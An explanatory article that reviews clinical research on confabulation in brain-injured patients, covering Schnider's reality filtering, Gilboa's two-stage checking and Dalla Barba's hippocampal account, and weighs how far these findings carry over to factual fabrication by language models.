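# What clinical confabulation research suggests about building self-monitoring into language models

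## What are confabulation and model fabrication?

Confabulation is a memory disturbance in which a person gives a false account of their past, present situation or plans, believing it and without intending to deceive anyone. Neurologists have published detailed cases since the 1880s, mostly of people with brain damage. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also produce false statements in confident, fluent prose, and some psychiatrists and computer scientists have borrowed the clinical word for these errors. If confabulating patients have lost some ability to check their own memories, language models may lack a similar check, and engineers might be able to build one.

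One of the best-known patients was a retired psychiatrist whom Armin Schnider and his colleagues treated in Geneva. An aneurysm, a bulging, weakened stretch of blood vessel, had burst on her anterior communicating artery, which links the two arteries that feed the front of the brain. Schnider's *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (2013) reports that she was convinced she worked at the clinic, and she kept leaving therapy sessions to see patients. *Memory and Reality* (2009), Schacter and Gaesser's review of Schnider's book on the subject, describes a "Mrs. B" who is probably the same woman. She complained of a ruptured vessel in her left leg, recalled a visit from her mother and brother that day, and looked forward to hosting a reception that evening. None of this was true, but some of it drew on real events. She had hosted many receptions as the wife of a state official, and a vessel had ruptured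 in her brain. The case report *Reality confusion in spontaneous confabulation* (2005), on a woman with the same injury, found that five minutes of intensive discussion could induce a false reality in her.

A model's errors look milder than a patient's. Sotorasib is a cancer drug that targets G12C, a mutant form of the protein KRAS. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* describes a model that, when asked the same question about the drug's target, sometimes answers G12C and sometimes G12D, a different mutation. A reader who sees only the wrong answer has no reason to doubt it. Invented references are a more familiar case, and *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) still lists them among ChatGPT's errors.

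### What separates confabulation from lying, delusion and hallucination

Most clinical definitions of confabulation require that the patient's account be false and that the patient not intend to deceive. The second condition rules out ordinary lying, though StatPearls, an online medical reference, gives confabulation the nickname "honest lying".

The first condition is open to question. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, points out that a patient with no access to his own biography might still give his correct age by chance. Bernecker would therefore define confabulation as an apparent memory that does not depend in the proper way on anything the person earlier experienced or learned. For patients, the distinction is mostly of philosophical interest, because it is their false stories that bring them to a clinician's attention. It matters more for a model, which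 can name sotorasib's target correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the model had stored the fact.

Delusion is harder to distinguish from confabulation. The usual distinction is that a confabulation resembles a false memory and a delusion resembles a false belief. Bernecker adds that delusions necessarily resist counter-evidence while confabulations need not, though many confabulations do. Schnider (2003) describes a patient in Berne who believed he was in Bordeaux. He conceded that the view from the window did not look like Bordeaux, and then said, "I am not crazy, I know that I am in Bordeaux!" StatPearls leaves open the possibility that confabulation and delusion may lie on one spectrum, which seems the safer position.

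In psychiatry, confabulation is different from hallucination, which means a sensory experience with no external stimulus. In Schnider's account, the psychiatrist was wrong about where she was and what she had to do there, but she did not hallucinate any patients.

### The forms of confabulation

In 1987 the neuropsychiatrist Michael Kopelman divided confabulations into provoked and spontaneous, a distinction clinicians still use. Provoked confabulations are responses to a question or a memory test. Spontaneous ones have no evident trigger, as when a patient volunteers a false story over dinner. Healthy people will also produce provoked confabulations if an interviewer presses them for details of a holiday they only half remember. Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, object that a number of confabulations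 fit neither category, and different authors have applied "provoked" both to stray words in a recall test and to false stories told in conversation.

Schnider replaced the pair with four forms, which Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues (2012), in *Forms of confabulation*, examined in 29 patients with amnesia.

The mildest form of confabulation is the intrusion, a word that a patient "recalls" from a list that did not contain it. Healthy people typically produce one or none. One patient in the study, a 58-year-old man whose brain had been deprived of oxygen, produced twenty, yet he knew where he was and did not act on false ideas. Another patient did act on false ideas but produced no intrusions. A clinician can therefore learn very little about the more serious forms by counting errors on a word list.

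Momentary confabulations, the form clinicians report most often, are false statements in conversation, usually in reply to a question. Dalla Barba and La Corte give the example of a 67-year-old woman whose doctor asked how her illness began. She said that it started with a sore throat, that she couldn't go to school because she couldn't swallow, and that her mother called the doctor.

Fantastic confabulations would make no sense in anyone's life. In the study by Nahum and colleagues, a 34-year-old man with brain damage after a cardiac arrest told staff for weeks about his spy missions. He also said that a helicopter full of armed soldiers had landed in his garden the day before to kill him.

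The psychiatrist had the last form, behaviourally spontaneous confabulation. Patients with this form act on their false ideas, at least occasionally, and are disoriented about time, place or their own circumstances. Ten of the 29 patients met these criteria. Five of them repeatedly tried to leave the ward to go to work. One prepared for dinner guests, and one believed he had to arrange the funeral of his wife and daughter, though both visited him regularly.

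Bizarre confabulations are memorable but unrepresentative. In the studies that Dalla Barba and La Corte review, implausible confabulations made up less than 5% of the total, and most of the rest were habits or repeated events that the patient took for a single recent episode. (Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, found fantastic confabulations in 12 of 20 patients, but this counts patients rather than confabulations, and in six of the twelve they were sporadic.) Ordinary confabulations sound plausible. One patient waiting for a brain scan told the radiologist that he had only come to the hospital with a friend, whose neurologist had noticed that the patient had problems too and sent him down. The radiologist suspected nothing. Only someone who knows the patient's real circumstances can catch such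 an error, and a reader must likewise know the facts to catch a plausible wrong answer from a model.

### Which diseases and lesions produce it

The Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff gave the classic description of confabulation in malnourished alcoholic patients. Korsakoff syndrome results from a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1) and damages structures deep in the brain, especially the mammillary bodies. Today, according to Schnider, behaviourally spontaneous confabulation most often follows a ruptured aneurysm of the anterior communicating artery, a head injury or encephalitis. Momentary confabulations occur in many more conditions, including Alzheimer's disease. Fantastic confabulations occur mainly in severe psychosis, dementia and acute confusion.

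Specialists disagree about where the damage behind confabulation lies, partly because they count different patients. Schnider holds that the behaviourally spontaneous form depends on the location of the damage, not the disease that caused it. Schnider reports that every such patient with a circumscribed lesion had damage to the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region on the underside of the frontal lobes near the midline, or to an area directly connected with it. This excludes patients with dementia or acute confusion. Dalla Barba and La Corte consider all kinds of confabulation and link it to damage in more than twenty brain regions. They also report spontaneous cases in which the orbitofrontal region and its connections were intact, which directly contradicts Schnider. The evidence suggests that orbitofrontal damage is a strong marker of one form of confabulation but a poor marker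 of confabulation in general. Competing theories try to explain what the region does and why damage to it produces false memories when other lesions produce only missing ones.

### Anosognosia

A patient can also be unaware of the deficit itself. Joseph Babinski, a French neurologist, introduced the term anosognosia in 1914 to describe stroke patients who did not know that one side of their body was paralysed, and later clinicians extended it to blindness, memory loss and other impairments. McGlynn and Schacter (1989), in *Unawareness of deficits in neuropsychological syndromes*, reserve the term for patients who cannot become aware of their deficit, not those who in some sense know about it but will not face it. StatPearls' *Anosognosia* (2023) gives its prevalence as 10% to 18% among stroke patients with weakness on one side and 81% among patients with Alzheimer's dementia.

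McGlynn and Schacter argue that severe memory loss is not enough to explain why some amnesic patients are unaware of it, and their cases support this. The patient H.M. became severely amnesic after surgeons removed the inner part of both temporal lobes, yet clinicians reported that he knew his memory was poor. N.A., amnesic for verbal material after an injury to the thalamus, could predict as well as a healthy person which facts he would recognise later. By contrast, many Korsakoff patients fail every question in a test of retention and still deny any memory defect. Unlike patients who know their memory is poor, those who don't tend to show signs of frontal-lobe damage.

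Unawareness can also be oddly narrow. A 76-year-old stroke patient acknowledged her failing memory and her paralysed left arm but denied that her left leg was paralysed. A man with a ruptured anterior communicating aneurysm overrated his own memory for about a year and a half but rated his wife's quite accurately.

A patient can therefore have a deficit without knowing it, and can be aware of one deficit but not another. McGlynn and Schacter find the evidence consistent with the idea that patients must be unaware of their deficit to confabulate, but unawareness is not enough, since some patients stop confabulating without ever gaining insight. For models, this suggests measuring how often a system is wrong separately from whether it carries any usable information about when it is wrong.

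### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and it computes its answers rather than looking up sentences in an archive. The software splits the user's question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. Many layers of arithmetic then produce an estimate of how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. A sampling routine picks one token and adds it to the text, and the computation runs again on the longer text until the routine picks a token that stands for "stop". A setting called temperature controls how closely the routine keeps to the most probable tokens. Raising it makes the routine pick less probable tokens more often, which leads to more mistakes.

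The parameters get their values in two phases. In the first, pretraining, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text and penalises it at each position by −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7 and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. An optimisation procedure then shifts all the parameters slightly to lower the average penalty, and repeats this many times. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so a false sentence counts as much as a true one. A pretrained model still carries knowledge, because much of what people write is factual and predicting it well requires capturing many factual regularities. This knowledge is spread over the parameters as tendencies to continue texts in certain ways.

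Pretraining alone produces a model that continues documents, and post-training turns it into an assistant. In post-training, developers train the model further on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that score well with human raters or automatic tests. This phase can teach a model to decline a question, but it can also discourage declining. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* attributes part of the problem of fabrication to training objectives that reward fluent answers over well-judged decisions not to answer.

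If, to use invented numbers, a model that has produced the text "sotorasib targets KRAS G12" gives C, the correct letter, a probability of 0.6 and D a probability of 0.3, sampling will produce D three times in ten. The grammar and confident tone will be the same either way, because the model learned the form of such sentences from many examples and the particular fact from far fewer. It can invent a reference in the same way, since it has thoroughly learned the pattern of surnames, year, plausible title and journal, whether or not the article exists. It writes "I don't know" only if training has made those words probable at that point. Many products now add a search step that places retrieved documents before the question. This changes the probabilities, often greatly for the better, but the model still turns them into sentences by the same procedure.

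### "Hallucination", "confabulation" or "fabrication"

These errors are usually called hallucinations, but Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) argue in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* that the name is wrong, because a hallucination is a perception and a language model has no sensory experience that it could mistake for reality. They prefer "confabulation", a mistaken reconstruction that its producer does not recognise as mistaken, though they grant that the word is less familiar and less evocative. They also favour it because they think it implies no consciousness or subjective experience, which is doubtful. The clinical definition depends on what the patient believes and intends, and a model errs "without intent to deceive" only in the sense that a thermometer does, since a thermometer cannot intend anything. Triviño and colleagues also include "great feelings of rightness" in their description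 of the disorder, which implies subjective experience.

De Boer and colleagues also prefer "confabulation" for text models and keep "hallucination" for speech-recognition software that transcribes words nobody spoke. They limit the likeness to outward behaviour and consider the underlying mechanisms fundamentally different. They also exclude errors learned from incorrect training text, because a model that repeats them is merely misinformed. The semantic entropy paper defines confabulation more narrowly, as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed used in sampling. A model that produced the same invented reference every time would be confabulating under Smith and colleagues' definition but not under this one, so a detection rate for "confabulations" is hard to interpret without knowing which definition the researchers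 used.

Below, "confabulation" means a false memory or account that a patient gives without intent to deceive, except where a quoted author applies the word to models. "Fabrication" means a false statement that a model presents as fact with no sign of doubt. It can have any cause, including a gap or error in the training text or chance in how the model samples words.

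## Why do some amnesic patients confabulate while others do not?

Severe memory loss alone does not make a person live in a false reality. All 29 patients whom Nahum and colleagues tested had severe amnesia, but only ten acted on false memories. Those ten averaged 9.3 on a 20-question test of time, place and personal circumstances. The others averaged 16.6, just inside the healthy range, so most of them knew roughly where they were and why. Milder confabulation is far more common, and all 19 patients who took a questionnaire on which healthy people normally give no false answers gave at least one.

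The amount of memory lost explains part of the difference. In a group of patients chosen for poor recall, the ten who confabulated remembered less of a word list after a delay than the others did. But some people who can store almost nothing new do not confabulate, and some confabulators do normally on a simple picture-recognition test. Patients also do not fill every gap with a story. When asked about an invented princess, most admit that they have never heard of her. Several research groups have therefore looked for the fault in what happens after a memory comes to mind.

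### Searching and checking

Some memories come back on their own, as when a song reminds someone of a particular summer, but others take effort. Most people trying to remember what they did three Saturdays ago recall nothing at first. They have to think of a cue, such as a dentist's appointment that week, use it to search their memory, and decide whether what comes up belongs to that Saturday or another one. The neuropsychologist Morris Moscovitch calls this effortful remembering strategic retrieval. According to Dalla Barba and La Corte's summary of his view, patients who have lost this ability accept the first idea that automatically comes to mind.

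Some evidence suggests that brain damage can disrupt the search for a memory while leaving the memory itself in place. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues, 2018) describes a study that sampled sixteen events from patients' lives over an extended period and later tested their recall. Patients with damage to the inner temporal lobes, which contain the hippocampus, recalled fewer events than healthy people did, and in much less detail. Patients with prefrontal damage recalled slightly fewer events and used no strategies of their own to put them in order, but they described the events they retrieved as fully as healthy people did. A poor search can explain why a patient comes up with the wrong memory or none, but not why the wrong memory seems right to the patient.

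Asaf Gilboa, Moscovitch and colleagues (2006), in *Mechanisms of spontaneous confabulations*, place the main fault in two checks that follow the memory search. Suppose someone asks Mrs. B, the patient who expected to host a reception, what she did last night. The question cues a search, which brings up a reception because she has hosted so many. In a healthy person, a fast, automatic check follows before any conscious thought about the memory. It produces either what Gilboa and colleagues call a feeling of rightness or a feeling that something is off. If the memory seems off, the person begins a slow, deliberate check against other things she knows, such as the fact that she is in hospital. If it seems right, the slow check doesn't start.

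This would explain how a patient can hold a belief that her own knowledge contradicts. Mrs. B might know everything she needs to reject the idea of the reception but never use that knowledge. It also suggests that amnesic patients whose fast check still works should often feel unsure, while confabulators, whose check has failed, should confidently accept details that anyone with the same knowledge would reject.

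### The test with aneurysm patients

Gilboa and colleagues compared four confabulating patients with eight patients who had had the same kind of aneurysm but did not confabulate, and with sixteen healthy people. The comparison with the eight patients matters most, because a difference from healthy people might reflect brain injury in general.

The team ran three experiments. One used a picture-recognition task that Schnider had developed to detect confabulators (described below), but confabulators were not the only ones who performed poorly on it. In another, participants retold fairy tales and Bible stories, and the confabulators added more false details. These errors were not simply a matter of mistaking old episodes of their lives for current ones, because the participants had not lived through the stories.

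The third experiment is the most relevant to the fast check. Participants judged details instead of producing them, so they had much less searching to do. Only the confabulators accepted implausible details, and they were confident whether or not they were right. We would expect a patient who had only lost the memories to guess and to know that he was guessing.

Four patients are a very small group, but even a group this small can be informative if its scores don't overlap with those of the other patients. There are 495 ways to pick four people out of twelve, so if all four confabulators did worse on some measure than all eight of the other patients, chance alone would produce that result about once in 495 times. But the result wouldn't establish that the four were typical, or that they differed from the eight only in how they checked their memories. Their injuries may have been larger or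 in a different place. This is hard to find out in patients with aneurysms because surgeons often stop the bleeding with a metal clip, which McCormick and colleagues point out can rule out an MRI scan. They add that lesions in this region also tend to cut connections to other parts of the brain, which makes it difficult to attribute a symptom to one area.

Gilboa's later and more complicated account, *Strategic retrieval, confabulations, and delusions* (2010), attributes confabulation to several deficits that occur together. The core ones affect the fast check, the slow check (which the paper calls an "editor") and the control processes used to decide whether to act on a memory. Adding control processes helps explain patients who tell false stories but don't act on them. It also makes the account harder to refute, because a patient who doesn't fit may have a different combination of deficits.

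### Schnider's reality filter

Schnider also proposes an early, automatic check, but a narrower one that registers whether a memory belongs to the present. The retired psychiatrist in Geneva really had spent her working life seeing patients, but she had lost the sense that this no longer applied. Schnider calls this check reality filtering, and his group devised a task to measure it.

In the first run of the task, participants see a long series of pictures and say "yes" to every repeat. Familiarity is enough to get this right, because any picture that looks familiar must have appeared earlier in the run. After a break of up to an hour for patients, or about a minute for healthy people, participants see the same pictures in a new order and are told to ignore the first run and say "yes" only to repeats within the second. Every picture now looks familiar, so familiarity is no longer enough.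 The first time a drawing of a teapot appears in the second run, for example, the right answer is "no", even though the participant saw it in the first run.

Nahum and colleagues score the confusion between the runs like this:

TCC = FP₂ / Hits₂ − FP₁ / Hits₁

TCC stands for temporal context confusion. Hits are the repeated pictures that the participant recognises, up to 40 per run. FP is the number of false positives, which are "yes" responses to pictures appearing for the first time in that run, up to 80. For example, a hypothetical patient with 30 hits in each run, 3 false positives in the first and 21 in the second would score 21/30 − 3/30 = 0.6. Subtracting the first run's ratio removes much of the effect of a poor memory or a general readiness to say "yes".

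In the group's early work, healthy people and non-confabulating patients scored below 0.3, and patients who acted on their confabulations scored 0.3 or more. In the study of 29 patients, those who acted on false memories averaged 0.52 and the rest averaged 0.18, but scores varied enough that the two groups probably overlapped.

A patient might fail the second run because new experiences leave too faint a trace to stand out from old ones, or because the patient cannot suppress old memories once something has called them up. The group used a version with four runs to distinguish these explanations. A faint trace should make patients miss more of the repeats, while a failure of suppression should make them wrongly say "yes" more often with each run. The confabulators' false positives rose steeply, but those of other amnesic patients stayed steady. Schnider concludes that the filter works by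 exclusion, marking the memories that do not belong to the present.

Healthy people find the task easy, so researchers can use it to observe the filter working normally. Brain scans during repeated runs showed activity in the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, the region where the patients' lesions overlapped most. Scalp electrodes recorded a negative voltage over the front of the head 200 to 300 milliseconds after each picture appeared, except when a picture appeared for the first time within the second run. Those are the pictures that confabulators get wrong. Activity connected with learning and recognition came later, at about 400 to 600 milliseconds. Schnider infers that the brain has already separated present from past before a person recognises what the memory is about. It is reasonable to hypothesise that patients lack this early step, but these recordings come from healthy volunteers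 and do not show it directly.

### An old expectation that will not go away

Schnider thinks the filter developed from a much older ability called extinction, which is learning that an expected outcome no longer occurs. In monkeys, many neurons in the corresponding part of the orbitofrontal cortex fire when an expected reward fails to arrive, and damage there specifically impairs extinction. The psychiatrist showed similar behavior when she kept looking for patients she never found.

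Nahum and colleagues tested extinction by showing participants two faces and asking them to predict which would have a black disk on its nose. The disk normally stayed with the same face. After four to six correct choices it did not appear, which meant that it had moved to the other face. Patients who acted on their confabulations stuck with the old face after 74% of these trials, compared with 24% for the other amnesic patients. A rule combining this error rate with delayed recall of the word list sorted 26 of 28 patients into the right group (the researchers left the man with the spy missions out of the comparison). That figure probably overstates the rule's accuracy, because the researchers derived the rule from the same patients they tested it on.

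Dopamine, a chemical messenger central to how the brain handles reward, may also play a role in confabulation. Healthy volunteers doing a very hard version of the picture task produced more false positives after taking L-dopa, which the body converts to dopamine, than after taking a drug that blocks dopamine.

The most persuasive evidence comes from recovery. The group followed eight confabulating patients over five years. Those who stopped confabulating also regained normal performance on the second run, while the others kept failing it. No other test of memory or planning tracked the patients' progress as reliably. A shared cause, such as general healing in the region, might still explain both changes. Even so, a deficit that changes with the symptom in the same person is better evidence than a difference between two small groups, whose members may differ in many other ways.

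### Do confabulators have a general problem with control?

A simpler theory is that confabulators have both amnesia and poor executive functions, the abilities involved in planning, switching between tasks and holding back a response. This theory does not require a special filter or a feeling of rightness. Schnider's main objection is that ordinary tests of these abilities do not reliably separate patients who act on their confabulations from other patients with equally severe amnesia.

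His own group's data are slightly mixed on this point. Nahum and colleagues gave patients the trail making test, in which they join numbers in order in part A and alternate between numbers and letters in part B. The extra time for part B measures how easily someone switches tasks. This extra time accounted for 70% of the variation between patients in false answers to the confabulation questionnaire, so executive problems seem to matter a good deal for what patients say in conversation. It also differed between the patients who acted on their false memories and the other amnesic patients, but once the researchers knew a patient's extinction errors and delayed recall, it did not help them tell the groups apart any better.

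Other findings on executive function are mixed. *Relationships Between Confabulations and Mental Time Travel in Alzheimer's Disease* cites evidence that executive functions can recover as confabulations decrease, but also studies in which amnesic patients had similar executive functions whether or not they confabulated. In Alzheimer's disease, executive functions and confabulations appear to be unrelated.

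A related proposal is that confabulators can't tell whether they experienced an event or only imagined it. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because one confabulating patient did no worse on tests of this ability than patients with frontal damage who did not confabulate.

This evidence counts heavily against the idea that poor executive control is the whole cause. Whether it also counts against Gilboa's account depends on the version. If a false feeling of rightness can stop the slow check from starting, a patient could do well on every test of deliberate reasoning and still confabulate. But the 2010 version makes a deficit in the slow check one of the requirements for confabulation, so a confabulator with normal executive scores is a problem for that version unless the slow check depends on something those tests do not measure.

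### Two faults instead of one

The same puzzle arises with delusions. In Capgras delusion, a patient believes that an impostor has replaced someone close to them. A common explanation starts with the loss of the emotional response that familiar faces normally produce, so that a spouse looks right but feels like a stranger. Yet some patients with frontal damage lose that response and never conclude that their spouses are impostors. The two-factor theory therefore adds a second fault, an impaired ability to evaluate and reject the strange idea.

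The philosopher William Hirstein applied similar reasoning to confabulation in his book *Brain Fiction* (2005). Langdon's *Confabulation and delusion* describes the two errors in his theory as a knowledge error, which disrupts how a person forms explanations, and a checking error, a failure to catch the resulting fabrication. Hirstein's theory covers a much wider range of cases than the clinicians' theories do, including healthy adults who make up excuses. A theory that broad may capture something common to all these cases, but it is less useful for explaining why one patient with a burst aneurysm packs her bag for work and another does not.

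Martha Turner and Max Coltheart divide checking into two stages. They propose that an unconscious process tags suspect ideas, which a separate set of conscious processes then examines. In their model, an untagged idea is accepted without examination. Confabulation and delusion may therefore begin with different faults, one in memory and the other in perception or emotion, but persist because of the same monitoring failure. This would explain the blurred boundary that clinicians report between the two conditions.

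A fast check that tags suspect memories differs slightly from Gilboa's feeling of rightness. If the check works this way, people accept memories by default, and damage to the check produces no unusual sensation. Patients would believe their false memories in the same way that everyone believes ordinary true ones. If the check instead has to supply a feeling of rightness, the damage must somehow produce that feeling for the wrong memories. The tagging account seems to require fewer assumptions, and it agrees with Schnider's evidence that the brain responds distinctively to memories that do not belong to the present.

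In *Memory monitoring failure in confabulation* (2010), Kan and colleagues looked for two stages of checking in people's general knowledge. They used semantic illusions, false statements that people accept because the wrong name has so much in common with the right one. For example, many people will agree that Moses took two animals of each kind onto the Ark, although they know it was Noah. The team asked confabulating patients, non-confabulating patients and healthy people to verify such statements, and varied how close the wrong name was to the right one, from very similar to unrelated.

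In all three groups, wrong names were harder to catch when they were more closely related to the right one. Both groups of patients had more trouble than healthy people with related names, but only the confabulators accepted an unusually large number of unrelated ones, comparable to agreeing that Napoleon, rather than Noah, loaded the Ark.

Kan and colleagues interpret the result with a two-process model of checking, which fits the pattern. Rejecting Moses takes a slow check, a deliberate comparison with what one knows about the flood, while a fast check should be enough to reject Napoleon. On this reading, several kinds of brain damage can weaken the slow check, and confabulators differ from other patients in that their fast check has failed too. But unrelated names are also easier to reject, so a single check that was weak in the non-confabulating patients and weaker still in the confabulators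 might produce much the same pattern.

### Dalla Barba's dissent

Gianfranco Dalla Barba rejects the idea that the frontal lobes check memories. His best-known objection is that such a check requires a homunculus, a little person inside the brain. An unconscious process that passes true memories on to consciousness and holds back false ones must already be able to tell them apart, and nobody has explained how it could.

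The objection applies less to Schnider's account than to the feeling of rightness. Schnider has a candidate mechanism in the neurons that fire when an expected reward does not arrive, and they can do so without any information about what is true. The feeling of rightness must depend on some property of the memory, and it is much less clear what that property is.

Dalla Barba and La Corte also doubt that anyone could verify a memory such as "Last night I had dinner at the restaurant" within 200 to 300 milliseconds. Schnider can answer that his filter only registers that the memory is not about the present, without verifying the dinner, and that the content comes later. But the timing comes from recordings of people looking at pictures, and a whole remembered evening may take longer to sort. They also object that the task's runs are minutes apart, while patients confuse episodes that are years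 apart. This is a fair criticism of the task as a model of the disorder, but it does not explain why performance on the task follows a patient's recovery so closely.

Dalla Barba and La Corte propose that the hippocampus places memories in a person's own past, present and future, and they use this process instead of a check to explain confabulation. When other brain areas send the hippocampus distorted information, it places that information in time as if it were accurate. This would explain why so many confabulations are habits that the patient reports as single events. As evidence, they cite an experiment in which participants saw some items once and others four times. Confabulators mistook the repeated items for ones they had seen only once, but other amnesic patients did not.

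The anatomical evidence for this view is that confabulators nearly always have at least part of a working hippocampus. Dalla Barba and La Corte cite a review of 79 cases, none with hippocampal damage, and 28 further patients with normal hippocampi. They argue that people who have completely lost the hippocampus on both sides are amnesic but do not confabulate. Schnider maintains that extensive hippocampal damage does not protect against confabulation. He cites a young lawyer with brain inflammation who searched desperately for her files because she believed a court was expecting her. Dalla Barba and La Corte reply that her right hippocampus was only mildly inflamed.

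Even if the anatomical claim is right, it does little to distinguish between theories that attribute confabulation to a faulty check. A person has to retrieve something before he can misjudge it, so all of these theories predict that confabulators still have some memory system that works. The experiment with repeated items is better evidence, because it shows confabulators making a specific error that a general loss of checking doesn't obviously predict.

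### What is still in dispute

Despite their disagreements, Gilboa, Schnider, and Turner and Coltheart all think that retrieving the wrong memory and failing to stop it are separate problems. They also think the process that stops wrong memories begins automatically, before deliberate thought.

Gilboa and Schnider disagree about what the automatic check does. In Gilboa's account, it applies to any memory, whether of last night or of a fairy tale. In Schnider's, it separates present reality from everything else, so its failure should leave knowledge of fairy tales intact. The evidence conflicts. Gilboa's confabulators made errors in fairy tales and Bible stories, and Kan's accepted absurd general statements. In the study by Nahum and colleagues, however, patients who acted on their false memories gave more false answers about their own lives than other amnesic patients did, but not significantly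 more about general knowledge. Nahum and colleagues add that even a patient with extremely severe confusion about reality may make no errors of general knowledge.

Differences in the kinds of patient studied can't fully explain the disagreement, since Gilboa's team also classified patients by whether they acted on false ideas. Nahum and colleagues suggest that the picture task becomes less reliable when researchers do not account for the severity of each patient's amnesia. They could be right, but one study had four confabulators and the other had ten, so a few unusual patients could produce the disagreement.

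Alternatively, both checks may exist, and an aneurysm in this part of the brain may often damage them together. If so, comparing more groups of patients would help only slowly, because few patients would have one check intact and the other missing. Treatment offers another way to test the theories. If improving patients' checking reduces their confabulations but leaves their memory as poor as before, it becomes much harder to argue that the check is a by-product. Triviño and colleagues have run a trial of this general kind.

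## How far does the comparison with language models hold?

People usually apply the word "confabulation" to language models because patients and models both seem to fill gaps. De Boer and colleagues define human confabulations as false memories that fill gaps in memory, and they see the likeness to models mainly in this gap-filling. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Confabulation* that people who lack information often fill in a consistent story, and that models do the same. The clinical evidence supports this account for some confabulations but not for the most severe ones.

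### Do patients fill gaps?

If patients confabulated to cover their ignorance, they should do it whenever they don't know an answer. Clinicians tested this by asking about things that don't exist, with questions such as "Where is Premola?", "Who is Princess Lolita?" and "What is a waterknube?" Confabulating patients answered these questions no more often than other amnesic patients did. Schnider reports that filling gaps in knowledge this way was not associated with disorientation or with acting on false memories.

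One could reply that these patients have lost memories of their own lives, not knowledge of geography. Dalla Barba and La Corte therefore point to questions that hardly anyone can answer, such as "What did you do on March 13, 1985?", and conclude that these disconfirm the gap-filling idea too. But *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* describes a man, C, who gave an unusual number of false answers to personal test questions to which the normal answer is "I don't know". An earlier patient of the same team had done the same. Two cases don't overturn the general result, but they suggest that some patients do fill gaps.

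Gap-filling seems most plausible for momentary confabulations, the false statements that patients make in conversation. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* traces the idea to 1901, when Bonhoeffer described a "confabulation of embarrassment" that makes up for a lost memory. Even then, the patient typically fills the gap with real memories from another time. Schnider accepts that gap-filling explains some momentary confabulations and thinks it may also influence what patients with the severe form talk about. A model that invents a reference is therefore more like a patient who improvises an answer than like the psychiatrist who left her therapy sessions to see patients.

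### What models do with questions they cannot answer

Language models do often fill gaps in their knowledge with wrong answers. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. It answered 30.0% correctly, declined 18.8% and got 51.3% wrong. The questions covered well-known facts, obscure facts that the training text probably contained, and events after that text ended. All 147 refusals were for questions about these recent events. The model answered every question about obscure facts and got two-thirds of them wrong, including who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. Nearly all the questions about recent events mention a year, and Kazei concludes that the refusals depend on signs that an event is recent, not on uncertainty.

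This is almost the reverse of the clinical result, since most patients readily admit that they have never heard of Princess Lolita. The two tests aren't identical, because Kazei's obscure questions had real answers and the model may have stored fragments of them. But *Where Confabulation Lives*, by Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, defines confabulation in a model as fabricating facts about unknown entities, which confabulating patients do no more than other amnesic patients.

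Models can also invent the evidence for an answer. *TRAPSBench* (2026) tested six models that take video as input on questions that could not be answered from the video. In 87% to 99% of the fabrications, depending on the model, the answer described something that the video did not show. *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners* (2024) gave models prompts that referred to a nonexistent section, and the models produced results as if it existed. Both papers tested small or superseded models, so the rates don't describe the strongest models of late 2026.

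A healthy person who guesses may be a better comparison for a language model than a patient who confabulates. In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) collected 212 wrong answers from a non-expert who wrote whatever came to mind without looking anything up. Asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR works, this person described a way of correcting badly folded proteins, which belongs to a neighbouring part of biology and sounds right to an outsider. Other answers used the right financial terms but got the tax rules backwards. Models make errors of this kind too, and the volunteer's errors would not suggest brain damage.

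### The rephrasing test

A wrong answer can mean that a model lacks a fact, or that it has the fact but did not produce it this time. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, try to separate these cases by asking the same question in other ways. They used up to 30 paraphrases that gave no hints, several wordings of the instructions and five settings for how the model picks its words. They then gave each question that the model had originally answered wrongly one of three labels:

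- It is a *semantic illusion* if at least one version of the question produces the right answer.
- It is *expressed uncertainty* if no version produces the right answer but at least one produces an admission of doubt.
- It is a *confabulation* if every version produces a wrong answer with no sign of doubt.

Kim and colleagues ran the test on two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using trivia and other short factual questions. They labelled the errors twice, first without and then with an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. They also re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting false answers. The methods received only the original question, so the invitation changed the labels but not the methods' task. The table gives the results for the methods that rely on signs of uncertainty, with the share of all errors under each label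 for comparison. Each cell shows the figure without the invitation, then a slash, then the figure with it.

| Label | Share of errors | Errors that detectors missed | Detected errors that methods corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 36% / 4% | 34.2% / 50.4% | 3.9% / 2.2% |
| Semantic illusion | 62% / 64% | 35.6% / 35.9% | 29.5% / 30.4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% / 32% | 22.9% / 30.8% | 0.0% / 0.4% |

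Most of the "confabulations" disappeared once the model was allowed to say it didn't know. This suggests that much of what looks like false confidence comes from the instructions rather than from a fixed inability to express doubt. The remaining 4% are errors that the model asserted under every condition, and the detectors missed half of them. But the methods varied so much that the average of 50.4% has a standard deviation of 33.5 points. Methods that supplied outside knowledge were better at correcting errors, but they still corrected only about 20% of those labelled confabulation.

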